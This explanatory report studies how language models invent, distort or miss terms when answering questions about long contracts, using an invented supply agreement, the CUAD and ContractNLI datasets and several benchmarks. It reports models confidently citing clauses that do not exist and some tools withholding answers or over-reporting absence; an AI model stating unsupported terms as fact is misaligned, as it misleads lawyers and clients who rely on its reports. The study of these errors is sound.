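# Hallucinated Facts and Overconfidence in Language Models Answering Questions About Long Legal Documents

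## How a language model answers a question about a contract

Lawyers and businesses now use language models, which are programs that generate text, to answer questions about long legal documents, such as who the parties are, when a contract ends, and what happens if a delivery is late. Sometimes the model reports a term that the document does not contain, and states it as confidently as the terms that are there. This is one kind of hallucination, which is any statement by a model that its source does not support. The model makes this error even though its input includes the document that would settle the question. In the better-known problem of invented court cases in legal briefs, the model typically had no source in its input.

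In an invented example, an 80-page supply agreement binds a Delaware seller and a Dutch buyer. It has an arbitration clause with New York as the seat, but no choice-of-law clause (also called a governing-law clause), where the parties choose which legal system governs their contract. Someone uploads the agreement and asks the model which law governs it. The model answers, "Delaware law, Section 14.2."

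Whatever Section 14.2 deals with, it does not choose a law. The seat of an arbitration determines which courts supervise the proceedings and under what procedural law. It leaves open which law governs the contract itself, and so does the seller's incorporation in Delaware. The right answer is that the agreement contains no choice of law, so that arbitrators would have to work one out from conflict-of-laws rules. (For a sale of goods between an American business and a Dutch one, they might well arrive at the United Nations convention on international sales, which both countries have joined.)

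### Tokens, probabilities and training

Before a model can process a contract, software splits the text into tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. In OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken*, the string "tiktoken is great!" becomes six tokens: "t", "ik", "token", " is", " great" and "!". An English token averages about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. OpenAI's *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise* equates 128,000 tokens with roughly 200 pages, and at that rate the supply agreement is about 51,000 tokens long.

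The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can process at once. It must hold the contract, the question, any instructions, and the answer as the model generates it. Some models first generate reasoning tokens that the user does not see, and these also take up space in the window.

What the model does with all this is predict. It has learned the statistical relationships between tokens, as GovTech Singapore's *Tokens* puts it in an introductory guide, and it produces the next token in a sequence. More exactly, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given everything that comes before. The program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the calculation again. If x stands for the contract and the question together, and y₁ to yₙ for the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

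P(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Engineers call the picking step sampling. Some systems always pick the most probable token. Others pick at random in proportion to the probabilities, often after a setting called temperature has sharpened or flattened them. In an invented example, the model begins its answer by assigning 45% to "Delaware", 25% to "New" (as in "New York"), and 20% to "The" (as in "The agreement does not specify"), with the rest spread across other tokens. Sampling from these probabilities without adjusting them would produce "Delaware" nearly half the time, and a user who asked again might get the correct answer.

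Once "Delaware" is part of the text, every later token depends on it. The word "law" becomes likely, and so does a section number, since answers about contracts usually cite one. The model generates "14.2" the same way it generated "Delaware". No separate routine looks up Section 14.2 in the contract unless the system's designers have added one.

The contract influences these probabilities through a mechanism called attention. For each token it processes, the model assigns weights to the earlier tokens and blends in information from them in proportion. When it processes "governs" in the question, for example, it can draw on "Delaware" on page 1 and "New York" in the arbitration clause. A missing clause has no tokens to receive weight, so the model has to infer its absence from the whole contract.

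The other influence is parametric knowledge, which the model absorbed in training rather than from the document it is given. Developers first train a model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, they adjust its parameters, the billions of internal numbers that determine its output. The training text very probably includes contracts, since American companies file thousands of them publicly, and many of those contracts involve a Delaware company and choose Delaware law. The document and the patterns learned in training both shape a single set of probabilities for the next token, so a reader cannot tell from the answer which of them produced it.

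After this first stage, a model only continues text, so it might follow a question about governing law with three more questions. To turn it into an assistant, developers first train it on sample conversations in which questions get helpful replies. Then people or other models compare pairs of its replies, and the developers adjust its parameters to make the preferred kind of reply more probable. When people make the comparisons, this second step is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. After this training, the model is very likely to follow a question with an answer.

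Baidya (2026) argues in *PassiveQA* that question-answering systems are built on the rarely stated assumption that every query has an answer. Baidya attributes the systems' readiness to answer to the first stage of training, but the experiments do little to support this because they compare finished systems with one retrained model and do not separate the stages.

### The whole document or selected passages

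The simplest way to give a model a contract is to place the full text in its context window. The alternative is retrieval, in which software selects passages and gives the model only those. The software first cuts the document into chunks; a user's post on OpenAI's developer forum, *File_search with max num results*, gives OpenAI's default chunk length as 800 tokens. The software then scores each chunk against the question by shared keywords, similarity of meaning, or both, and passes the highest-scoring chunks to the model. At 800 tokens per chunk, the supply agreement would make about 64 chunks, of which the model might receive a handful.

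Users often cannot tell which method a product has applied. OpenAI says ChatGPT Enterprise puts up to 110,000 tokens of uploaded text directly into the context window, though it warns that the details may change. The whole supply agreement would fit. If a single document is longer, the first 110,000 tokens go into the window and the rest is available only through search. Drafters usually put the choice of law among the general provisions near the end, so that clause is among the first to be left out of the window when a contract exceeds the limit.

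Claude similarly switches to retrieval automatically when the files in a project approach the limit of its context window, according to Anthropic's *Retrieval augmented generation (RAG) for projects*. A successful upload does not prove that the model has processed the whole file. OpenAI's *Uploading files and audio to ChatGPT* sets the cap for a text document at 2 million tokens, more than fifteen times the 128,000-token window of ChatGPT Enterprise.

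If an agreement has no choice-of-law clause, a model given the whole text can, in principle, determine that, but a model given six passages has grounds to conclude only that those six contain none. Because a search ranks passages, it can return its best matches even when all of them are poor. A search for "governing law" in the supply agreement would probably return the arbitration clause, a promise to comply with applicable laws, and the opening paragraph with the words "a Delaware corporation". These are distractors, passages that resemble the answer to a question but do not answer it. Baidya describes the standard system as taking the highest-scoring chunks and generating the most fluent completion from them.

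Searching more than once helps somewhat. According to OpenAI, some models search once per question, while reasoning models typically search two or three times and can adjust each search based on what the last one found. But three searches that find nothing are still weaker evidence that something is missing from a document than reading the whole document and not finding it.

### CUAD and ContractNLI

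Most of the evidence on how models handle missing contract terms comes from two public datasets, both from 2021. *CUAD* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced the one with the longer documents, the Contract Understanding Atticus Dataset, built with the Atticus Project, a non-profit organization of legal experts. It contains 510 commercial contracts of 25 types, including supply, franchise and licensing agreements. Annotators searched each contract for 41 kinds of clause and marked every relevant passage, 13,101 in all. One of the 41 is the governing-law clause, which is the subject of the question in the example: "Which state/country's law governs the interpretation of the contract?"

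Law students marked the clauses after 70 to 100 hours of training, and experienced lawyers reviewed their work. The team also ran a commercial review tool over the contracts and checked by hand every clause that the tool flagged but the students had not marked. On average, the marked text for any one category fills about 0.25% of a contract.

CUAD's contracts come from EDGAR, the filing system of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that they are more complicated and more heavily negotiated than contracts in general. They also vary widely in length, which matters because answers tend to get worse as documents get longer. *ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave 19 models the full text of each of the 102 contracts in CUAD's test split, the part set aside for evaluation. These ranged from about 600 to 301,000 characters. The longest is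 roughly 75,000 tokens, which fits easily in a 128,000-token window, so results on CUAD don't show how models perform on the largest deal files.

*LexGLUE* (2021), a collection of tests for legal language, left out CUAD partly because CUAD's labels were inconsistent. Some annotations identify a party to a contract by company name alone, while others include the whole phrase that defines the party. Such inconsistency distorts scores for exact wording more than scores for whether a clause exists.

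*ContractNLI* (Koreeda and Manning, 2021) applies natural language inference (NLI), the task of judging whether one text follows from another, to 607 non-disclosure agreements. Annotators compared each agreement with the same 17 statements, for example that the party receiving confidential information shall not reverse engineer objects that embody it. An agreement that forbids reverse engineering entails this statement, and one that permits it contradicts the statement. If an agreement does neither, the label is "not mentioned". For entailment and contradiction, the annotators also marked the sentences that justify the label.

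Koreeda and Manning left out statements that only say whether a clause is present, because earlier datasets covered those. ContractNLI therefore tests whether a system can tell a contract that rules something out from one that leaves it open, while CUAD tests whether it can find a clause or recognize that there is none. ContractNLI's documents average about 2,250 tokens, less than a twentieth of the length of the supply agreement.

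Even at that length, the relevant text is often scattered. Koreeda and Manning found the evidence in separate places in 28% of the cases they examined. In 12%, an exception within the same passage reversed a general rule, as when a ban on disclosure to "any person" is followed by an exemption for employees. In another 7%, the exception was elsewhere in the contract, sometimes pages away. Retrieval can easily return such a rule without its exception.

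### How often the right answer is "not there"

Much of contract review involves looking for terms that may not be in the contract. Hendrycks and colleagues write that, at the most basic level, a lawyer must establish whether the relevant clauses exist, what they provide and where they are. They add that in many transactions, companies spend hundreds of thousands of dollars just to have lawyers verify that the contracts contain no problematic obligations.

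Tekin (2026), in *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD*, counts 4,182 questions in the test split, 41 for each of the 102 contracts, and 2,938 of them (70%) have no annotated answer. The product of 41 and 102 is 4,182, not the 4,128 that Liu and colleagues report. An average contract has about 29 absent-term questions, which ask about a term that the contract does not contain. A system could find every existing clause without error and still ruin the review by inventing answers to the absent-term questions.

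The proportion differs widely from one kind of clause to the next, as a selection from Tekin's counts shows.

| Clause type | Test contracts with an annotated clause | Test contracts without one |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | 102 | 0 |
| Governing law | 83 | 19 |
| Anti-assignment (consent or notice before a transfer of the contract) | 72 | 30 |
| Cap on liability | 44 | 58 |
| Change of control (rights that arise if a party is sold) | 26 | 76 |
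| Most favored nation (a right to match better terms given to others) | 3 | 99 |
| Source code escrow (software code deposited with a third party) | 1 | 101 |

Governing law is one of the most common clauses, appearing in four in five of these contracts. A model that went by what contracts usually contain would therefore be right most of the time but wrong about the supply agreement. The error is also hard to measure, because the 19 contracts without the clause are a small sample for estimating how often a model invents a choice of law.

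Tekin also cautions that a missing annotation does not prove that the contract lacks the clause. Annotators overlook things, some clauses are ambiguous, and no lawyer re-examined the errors in that study. Some answers counted as inventions on CUAD may therefore refer to real clauses that the annotators missed.

Training can push a model toward inventing clauses or toward overlooking them. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained models on CUAD, they cut the contracts into overlapping windows, and more than 99% of the windows contained none of the 41 clause types. The models typically learned to return nothing every time, which was usually correct, so the team had to give the empty windows less weight. Those were small models built only to mark passages. A general assistant has probably been trained on far more questions with answers than without, which would make it more likely to answer, although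 in tests such models overlook clauses as well as invent them.

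## What counts as an invented detail

The answer "Delaware law, Section 14.2" gives a term that isn't in the supply agreement. Models also make other mistakes about contracts, and a reviewer has to look in different places to catch them. Most errors are one of four kinds.

| Error | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | States that the document contains a term that it does not contain | The agreement sets no limit on liability, and the model reports a cap of $5 million. |
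| Distortion | Finds the right clause but reports its content wrongly | The cap on liability has an exception for fraud, and the model reports a cap without exceptions. |
| Omission | Reports that a term is absent, or leaves it out, when the document contains it | Section 9 forbids assignment without consent, and the model reports no restriction on assignment. |
| Misattribution | Reports a term from another document as a term of this one | A distribution agreement in the same folder chooses English law, and the model reports English law as the choice in the supply agreement. |

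A misattributed term, like a fabricated one, does not appear in the supply agreement, but it can be harder to catch. Its wording comes from another document in the folder, so a reviewer who searches the whole folder will find it and may not check which document it is in.

Other classifications make similar distinctions. *HAD* (2025) sorts hallucinations into 11 categories, including "baseless information", "contradiction with input content" and "information omission", which are similar to fabrication, distortion and omission. It treats baseless information as an error only in tasks that require strict adherence to the given text. Answering a question about what a contract provides requires that adherence, unlike drafting a new clause.

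*LegalHalluLens* (Yadav and Gurugubelli, 2026), an audit of models on CUAD, also separates invented clauses, missed clauses and wrong content. Within wrong content, it distinguishes between dropped and added conditions. An added condition is a borderline case, because a model that attaches a fraud exception to a cap that has none has arguably fabricated the exception. The simplest convention is to call this a distortion, because the clause the user asked about exists.

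If Section 9 of an agreement restricts assignment, the answer "The agreement does not restrict assignment" is a hallucination because it is a false statement about the source. A summary that omits Section 9 can do the same damage without stating anything false.

### Truth and support

An answer can be true without any support in the document, and it can also have full support and be false. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, express the difference formally. They divide an answer a into separate claims c and compare each one with a reference text R. They write R ⊨ c when R provides sufficient evidence for the claim, and R ⊨ ¬c when R contradicts it. An answer fails the test of faithfulness if

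some claim c in a has R ⊭ c,

that is, if R does not support the claim. It fails the test of factual correctness if

some claim c in a has R ⊨ ¬c, or c is a specific factual claim and is false.

An answer that gets the main point right and adds a true detail missing from the reference passes the test for correctness but fails the test for faithfulness.

Valjakka and colleagues studied general-knowledge questions with short reference answers, where researchers usually want to measure correctness. They had people label 900 answers for correctness and compared those labels with automated graders' verdicts. For most combinations of grader and model, agreement improved when the grader was told to judge correctness instead of faithfulness. Two studies can therefore both report a "hallucination rate" while counting different answers. Valjakka and colleagues accept that faithfulness is often the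 right target when the model works from supplied text.

An answer about a contract can be a claim about the text or about the legal position. "The agreement chooses Delaware law" is a claim about the text. If the model has the whole text, that claim is almost always true when the text supports it and false when it doesn't. "Delaware law governs the agreement" is a claim about the legal position, which depends on statutes, treaties and perhaps other documents. A user who asks "Which law governs?" may want either, but an answer that cites "Section 14.2" is a claim about the text.

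An answer can also be supported by the document but false. Suppose the agreement describes the seller as a Delaware corporation, but the seller has since moved its incorporation to Texas. A model that answers "Delaware" is faithful to the document and wrong about the company. Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, a study of what models know about case law, point out that this conflict is unavoidable when a prompt contains a falsehood, because a response that is faithful to the prompt will then be false about the world. For contract review, support is the better first test, because the reviewer usually wants to know what the parties agreed and can check that by reading. The answer can avoid making a false claim about the company by attributing the description to the document, as in "the agreement describes the seller as a Delaware corporation".

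### Variants of the supply agreement

Suppose a user asks which law an agreement chooses, and the model answers, "New York law, under the arbitration clause." Fabrication is a better label for this answer than distortion because the agreement contains no choice of law, even though the arbitration clause exists and mentions New York. If the user had asked what the arbitration clause provides, the same answer would be a distortion of that clause.

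*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) proposes labels for how well a legal source supports a claim. The "no address" label, for a source that is on topic but doesn't address the point, fits the arbitration clause here. A faithful answer would be that no clause chooses the governing law and that the arbitration clause only sets New York as the seat. A lawyer might still argue that the seat suggests which law the parties had in mind. On Taranukhin and Shwartz's account, a model may offer such an argument if it labels the argument as one and discloses what weighs against it.

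The clause may also be in a different document that forms part of the contract. For example, Section 2 of the supply agreement may incorporate a master agreement by reference, and Section 20 of the master agreement may choose English law. A model with both documents can correctly answer "English law" and cite both sections. Taranukhin and Shwartz call this inferential support, in which the source supports the claim through a legal step such as a definition or an incorporated rule. Citing Section 14.2 of the supply agreement instead would be a misattribution. This error is fairly mild because the clause still applies through incorporation, but the reviewer will not find it in the cited section.

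If the user uploaded only the supply agreement, "There is no choice-of-law clause" is accurate but misleading, because it omits Section 2, which bears directly on the question. A faithful answer would be: "This document has no choice-of-law clause of its own. Section 2 incorporates a master agreement, which is not among the files and may contain one." CUAD's labels cover passages within each contract, so a test built on them would accept the shorter answer.

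Amendments create the opposite problem, because the old text is still there but no longer in force. Suppose Section 14.2 did choose Delaware law, but the parties later signed an amendment choosing Dutch law. If the model has only the original agreement, "Delaware law, Section 14.2" is faithful to its source but false about the current contract. If the model has both documents, the same answer is a distortion, because Dutch law governs when the two are read together. A faithful answer would be "Dutch law, under the amendment, which replaced the choice of Delaware law in Section 14.2."

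Retrieval makes this mistake easy because the superseded clause can match the question much better than the amendment does. An amendment may be a single line, such as "In Section 14.2, replace 'Delaware' with 'the Netherlands'", which has little in common with a question about governing law.

The hardest case to classify is a lucky guess. The user did not upload the agreement's Annex D, which chooses Dutch law. The model still answers "Dutch law, as the agreement provides", apparently based on the buyer's address. The answer is true of the full contract, but it is a fabrication when measured against the text in the model's input.

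A true answer is still an error if the model guessed it. The model would have given the same answer if Annex D had chosen Swiss law, and the reader cannot tell the two situations apart. An answer key based on the full contract would mark the guess correct, so accuracy scores can include some luck. The faithful answer is that the uploaded pages contain no choice of law and that Annex D is missing. The model could add that Dutch law is a possibility, given the buyer's location, as long as it presents this as a guess and not as a contract term.

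### When default rules supply the law

When the parties to a contract haven't chosen a governing law, a model could also work out which law a court or tribunal would apply and then present the result as a clause in the contract. The legal analysis might even be right, depending on the rules for such contracts.

If the supply agreement is a contract for the sale of goods, the starting point is the United Nations Convention on Contracts for the International Sale of Goods. Under Article 1(1)(a), it applies when the parties have their places of business in different countries that have both joined it, as they do here. The parties do not have to choose it, although Article 6 lets them exclude it. The convention covers the formation of the contract and the rights and obligations of buyer and seller. Article 4 leaves out the contract's validity and ownership of the goods, so some national law has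 to govern those.

The applicable national law depends on who decides the case. A Dutch court would apply the European Union's Rome I Regulation. Under Article 4(1)(a), the contract is governed by the law of the country where the seller has its habitual residence, which for a company is its place of central administration (Article 19). Rome I treats each American state as a country for this purpose, so Ohio law would normally govern a contract with a seller incorporated in Delaware but run from Ohio. Article 4(3) makes an exception when the contract is manifestly more closely connected with another country.

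American courts use different tests. Many follow the *Restatement (Second) of Conflict of Laws*, a summary of legal principles by the American Law Institute, a private legal organization. Section 188 covers contracts that have no choice-of-law clause. According to the Institute's *Tentative Draft No. 3* (2022), courts consider the places of contracting, negotiation and performance, the location of the subject matter, and the domicile of the parties. They then use the factors in Section 6 to identify the state with the most significant relationship. These factors include the policies of the states concerned, the parties' justified expectations, and the certainty and predictability of the result.

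Under this approach, the seller's incorporation in Delaware matters little. If the parties negotiated in Rotterdam and the seller delivers there, there would be a good case for applying Dutch law. Arbitrators may have more freedom than either court, since many sets of arbitration rules let them apply the law they consider appropriate.

None of these routes leads to Delaware law without further facts. But even a model that got the whole analysis right would be fabricating if it attributed its conclusion to Section 14.2. This matters because a clause usually settles which law applies, whereas the other side can contest a forecast based on default rules. A lawyer who believes the clause exists will also see no reason to ask for one while the parties are still negotiating.

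A faithful answer might read: "The agreement contains no choice-of-law clause. If it is for a sale of goods, the UN sales convention probably applies. The law for matters outside the convention would depend on the tribunal and on facts such as where the seller runs its business." Refusing to discuss the governing law at all would avoid the fabrication but withhold useful information. Taranukhin and Shwartz make the same point about broad refusals after scoring 18 sample answers. They wrote the answers themselves to try out their labels, so the scores are not evidence of how models behave.

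### Questions about the law at large

A model that predicts what a tribunal would do is answering a question about the law in general, as were the models in the best-known early studies of legal hallucination. Dahl and colleagues distinguish closed-domain hallucinations, which conflict with the prompt, from open-domain ones, which conflict with the training text or the facts of the world. An invented contract clause is a closed-domain hallucination, but Dahl and colleagues measured only conflicts with the facts of the world.

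"Large Legal Fictions" tested language models on random samples of cases from all three levels of the US federal courts. The 14 tasks ranged from confirming that a named case exists to stating its central holding. Answers to nine of the tasks were checked against known facts, such as which court decided the case or who wrote the opinion. Answers to the other five were checked for contradictions. On the nine tasks with known answers, the models hallucinated between 58% of the time (GPT-4) and 88% (Llama 2). They did better on newer and more prominent cases.

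Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested commercial research tools that retrieve legal documents before answering. They registered 202 queries in advance so that they could not choose questions based on the results, and ran them in the spring of 2024. The set included bar-exam questions, questions on which courts disagree, and 22 questions with a false premise. Legal experts graded the answers by hand. On a sample of 48, another grader agreed with the original labels 85% of the time.

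Magesh and colleagues grade an answer's correctness separately from its citations. An answer is correct if it is factually accurate and relevant. A correct answer is grounded if it cites valid legal sources for its key claims, ungrounded if it cites nothing for them, and misgrounded if it cites a source that does not support them. They count an answer as hallucinated if it is incorrect or misgrounded, and as incomplete if it is a refusal or ungrounded. Under this scheme, the lucky guess about Annex D would be incomplete if the answer were "Dutch law" and a hallucination if it were "Dutch law, Section 14.2".

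"Hallucination-Free? Assessing the Reliability of Leading AI Legal Research Tools" uses "grounded" in a legal sense, which is stricter than the usual sense in computer science. If a search returns a case from the wrong jurisdiction and the model reports it accurately, the answer still counts as misgrounded.

By these definitions, LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on more than one query in six, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research hallucinated on a third. Lexis+ AI was accurate (both correct and grounded) on 65% of queries and Westlaw's tool on about 42%. Ask Practical Law AI was accurate on 19%, mainly because it gave incomplete answers to 62%. All three hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without a database.

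LexisNexis advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations". Magesh and colleagues say this is true only in the narrow sense that the links lead to real documents. In one answer, Lexis+ AI presented the "undue burden" test for abortion laws as current and cited a real case that described it, although the Supreme Court had overruled the decision behind the test. Presenting an overruled test as current law is like quoting Section 14.2 after the amendment.

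The figures are now mainly of historical interest. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* notes that the study predates LexisNexis's Protégé and Thomson Reuters's CoCounsel, both released in 2025. The rates also don't carry over to contract review, where the model already has the source.

Later tests are few and hard to compare. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a survey of legal AI studies, finds that the studies measure different tasks and that each covers particular tools at one point in time. For *VLAIR* (2025), the benchmarking company Vals AI put about 200 US research questions to three specialist tools and ChatGPT in July 2025. When the products gave a response, their accuracy was similar, at 78% to 81% for the specialist tools and 80% for ChatGPT, but the specialist tools scored an average of 6 points higher on citation quality.

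Vendors could withdraw from the Vals test before publication, and at least one participant was a Vals customer. The market leaders were missing, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*.

*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested Westlaw and Lexis products on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about whether a state's unemployment insurance law has a given provision. These resemble absent-term questions, with a state code in place of a contract. Westlaw AI was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%, while answering yes to everything would have scored 50%. The two tools tended to make opposite errors. Westlaw AI reported a provision 596 times when the answer key had none. Lexis+ AI did so only 97 times, but it found 29% of the provisions in the key.

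The comparison has weaknesses. The researchers had to cut the background they supplied with each question to fit Westlaw's 300-character limit. The answer key, compiled by government lawyers, omitted some real provisions, so some of the 596 may not be inventions. Afane and colleagues corrected for these omissions only when scoring STARA, a rival tool that some of them had helped build, which raised its accuracy from 83% to 92%.

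Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested how models respond when the right answer is missing from a list of choices. Each question gave a passage from a court opinion and asked which of several holdings the court had attributed to a case it cited. In 1,670 of 5,314 questions, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case, so the correct choice was "none of these". Six general-purpose models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those questions. When the right holding was available, they wrongly chose "none" less than 8% of the time. Demir ran the models with low or no reasoning, so they may do better with more computation.

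## How often models invent or miss contract terms

To measure how often models invent terms, researchers need contracts whose contents they already know. They ask a model whether each contract contains a given term and compare the answers with the annotators' labels. When the term is there, the model either finds it (a true positive, TP) or misses it (a false negative, FN). When the term is not there, the model either reports its absence (a true negative, TN) or claims to have found it (a false positive, FP). If C is the number of terms that the model finds but reports wrongly, the three main error rates are:

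false-acceptance rate = FP / (FP + TN)

false-rejection rate = FN / (FN + TP)

content-error rate = C / TP

The false-acceptance rate measures fabrication, the false-rejection rate measures omission, and the content-error rate measures distortion. The false-acceptance and false-rejection rates mean little in isolation, because a program that answered "not there" to every question would never invent a clause but would miss every clause that exists.

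A false acceptance can quote real contract text. The main benchmarks ask models to quote the relevant passage, so a model that quotes the arbitration clause as the choice of law commits a false acceptance even if the quotation is accurate. A reviewer who only searches for the quoted words will find them and may be reassured. Neither LegalHalluLens nor ContractEval reports how many false acceptances quote text that is not in the contract.

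### Four models on 510 contracts

The most detailed figures come from LegalHalluLens (June 2026). Yadav and Gurugubelli gave four models the full text of all 510 CUAD contracts. In response to a single prompt, the model had to quote every relevant passage for each of the 41 clause types or mark the clause as not present. The researchers ran each model three times at temperature zero and collected 249,252 answers.

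| Model | False acceptance | False rejection | Content errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.1% | 4.5% | 50.9% |
| Qwen3 32B | 13.4% | 10.8% | 52.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% | 11.6% | 51.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.7% | 18.0% | 56.5% |

The models rank in exactly the opposite order on false rejection as on false acceptance. They therefore seem to differ more in how readily they report finding a term than in how well they read contracts. Llama 3.3 has the highest overall accuracy on whether a clause exists, at 89.0%, and Gemini 3 Flash has the lowest, at 85.6%. Since most of the questions are about absent terms, a tendency to answer "not present" raises overall accuracy.

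The prompt made it fairly easy for the models to avoid inventing terms. It instructed them to use only the contract text, offered "not present" as an answer for every clause type, and asked for a second scan before the final output. A user who just asks "Which law governs?" gives none of these instructions, so invention may be more common in ordinary use. But the models also had to answer 41 questions at once, which could have raised error rates compared with a single question.

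### The errors in one contract

The 102 contracts in CUAD's test split have an average of 28.8 absent clause types and 12.2 present ones, according to Tekin's counts. At GPT-5.2's error rates, a review of one such contract would come out as follows:

invented clauses: 0.118 × 28.8 ≈ 3.4

missed clauses: 0.116 × 12.2 ≈ 1.4

clauses correctly found: 12.2 − 1.4 = 10.8

invented share of reported clauses: 3.4 / (3.4 + 10.8) ≈ 24%

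Nearly a quarter of the clauses that GPT-5.2 reported would not be in the contract, even though its false-acceptance rate is only 11.8%. This is because there are more than twice as many opportunities to invent a clause as to find one. The same calculation gives similar results for the other models.

| Model | Invented per contract | Missed per contract | Invented share of reported clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
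| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.5 | 0.5 | 32% |
| Qwen3 32B | 3.9 | 1.3 | 26% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.2 | 2.2 | 18% |

How far a reviewer should trust a reported clause also depends on how common that clause is. If a fraction p of contracts contain it, and FAR and FRR are the false-acceptance and false-rejection rates, then

invented share = (1 − p) × FAR / [(1 − p) × FAR + p × (1 − FRR)].

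If GPT-5.2's average rates held for every clause type, a larger share of its reports would be false for rare clauses than for common ones. Of the 102 test contracts, 83 have a governing-law clause, so the model would find about 73 real ones and invent about 2, making 3% of its reports false. Only 3 contracts have a most-favored-nation clause, so it would find 2 or 3 real ones and invent about 12, making roughly four in five reports false. Error rates differ between clause types, so these figures illustrate the effect of rarity and are not estimates for the two clauses.

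Gaps in CUAD's annotations make invention look more common than it is. If the annotators overlooked a real clause in 2% of the cases they left blank, about 0.5 of GPT-5.2's 3.4 "invented" clauses per contract would be real, and its corrected false-acceptance rate would be about 10%. The actual share of overlooked clauses is unknown.

Training exposure would probably have the opposite effect. CUAD's contracts and labels are public, so a model that learned some of them in training could do better on CUAD than on a confidential agreement it has never seen.

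### Wrong content in clauses that exist

Yadav and Gurugubelli begin their paper with a hallucination rate of about 52%. This is the content-error rate, which covers only clauses that the model correctly identified as present, so it does not mean that models invent half the clauses they report. The rate varies much more by type of clause than by model.

| Category | Clause types in CUAD | Content errors, lowest to highest model |
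|---|---|---|
| Numeric, such as a cap on liability | 5 | 66.8% to 74.3% |
| Obligations and entitlements, such as a limit on assignment | 27 | 64.8% to 73.6% |
| Factual (document name, parties, governing law) | 3 | 36.0% to 46.9% |
| Dates and durations | 6 | 29.0% to 35.1% |

Within the obligations category, the rate averaged over the four models ranges from 42.7% for termination for convenience (a right to end the contract without cause) to 88.6% for duties that continue after termination.

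These rates are probably too high. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared each quoted passage with CUAD's annotation and was instructed to reject the answer if any amount, date, exception or degree of obligation differed. But the models under test were instructed to quote every relevant passage, including exceptions and cross-references, so a model that correctly quoted an exception the annotators had left unmarked would count as wrong.

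Between 62% and 71% of the content errors carried the label "scope", which is broad enough to include such mismatches. No lawyer checked a sample of the verdicts, as Yadav and Gurugubelli acknowledge. (False acceptance and false rejection don't have this weakness, because they depend only on CUAD's labels.)

The difference between categories is more credible than the absolute scores, but strict grading contributes to that difference too. An expiration date is a single value, while an obligation can have a condition, an exception and a geographic limit, and a mismatch in any of them makes the whole answer wrong.

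Llama 3.3's restraint led it to miss many numeric clauses. It missed 52.8% of them, and it both found and correctly reported 12.1%. The prompt may have caused some of the misses. CUAD's definition of a cap on liability includes a time limit for bringing claims, but the researchers added a note that the clause must state a maximum amount or a formula, so a model that followed the note would miss some clauses that CUAD counts.

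Yadav and Gurugubelli also measure whether content errors tend to add conditions or drop them. Their Risk Direction Index is

RDI = (p_extra − p_missing) / 100,

where p_extra is the percentage of content errors in which the model added a condition, and p_missing is the percentage in which it left one out. The index would be +1 if every error added a condition and −1 if every error dropped one.

| Model | Risk Direction Index | 95% interval |
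|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +0.161 | +0.151 to +0.170 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.024 | −0.035 to −0.015 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.190 | −0.198 to −0.180 |
| Qwen3 32B | −0.202 | −0.212 to −0.193 |

GPT-5.2 and Qwen3 make content errors at almost the same rate, but 21.0% of GPT-5.2's errors are added conditions, while 23.7% of Qwen3's are dropped conditions. If Qwen3 dropped the 50-mile radius from a non-compete clause, for example, a client would think the restriction was broader than it is.

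The index leaves out clauses that the model invented entirely. Gemini 3 Flash has the highest false-acceptance rate of the four, but its index is close to zero. The narrow intervals also reflect only sampling variation. If GPT-5.2 tends to quote longer passages than the annotators marked, the judge could have labeled the extra text as added conditions, and a larger sample would not correct that.

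According to Yadav and Gurugubelli, a positive index is safer where a missed obligation creates liability, because reviewers can see an added condition and reject it. This holds only if reviewers compare the answer with the contract. They also warn that if a model invents a liability cap and reviewers miss it, the cap may mislead a client for months.

### Missed clauses in ContractEval

ContractEval, from August 2025, covers more models but focuses on missed clauses. Liu and colleagues asked each model to quote the sentences that answered a question about a contract, or to reply "no related clause". They counted how often a model gave that reply when CUAD contained a marked clause that answered the question.

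Five of the open-model configurations wrongly replied "no related clause" more than 20% of the time, with a maximum of 30.6%. Three of those five are versions of Qwen3 8B at different levels of numerical compression. The rate was 1.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.5% for Claude Sonnet 4, and 7.1% for GPT-4.1. When Qwen3 8B reasoned before answering, its rate fell from 24.8% to 11.0%.

The rates Liu and colleagues report must be proportions of the questions with a marked clause, which makes them false-rejection rates. They define the rate as a proportion of "test cases", which could mean all the questions, but only 29.7% of the questions have a marked clause, so a rate of 30.6% would then be impossible.

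The paper gives no false-acceptance rates, although its other scores contain enough information to estimate them. Precision, P, is the share of counted detections that are right, and recall, R, is the share of marked clauses that the model quotes in full. The F1 score combines precision and recall equally, while F2 gives more weight to recall:

2 / F1 = 1/P + 1/R

5 / F2 = 1/P + 4/R

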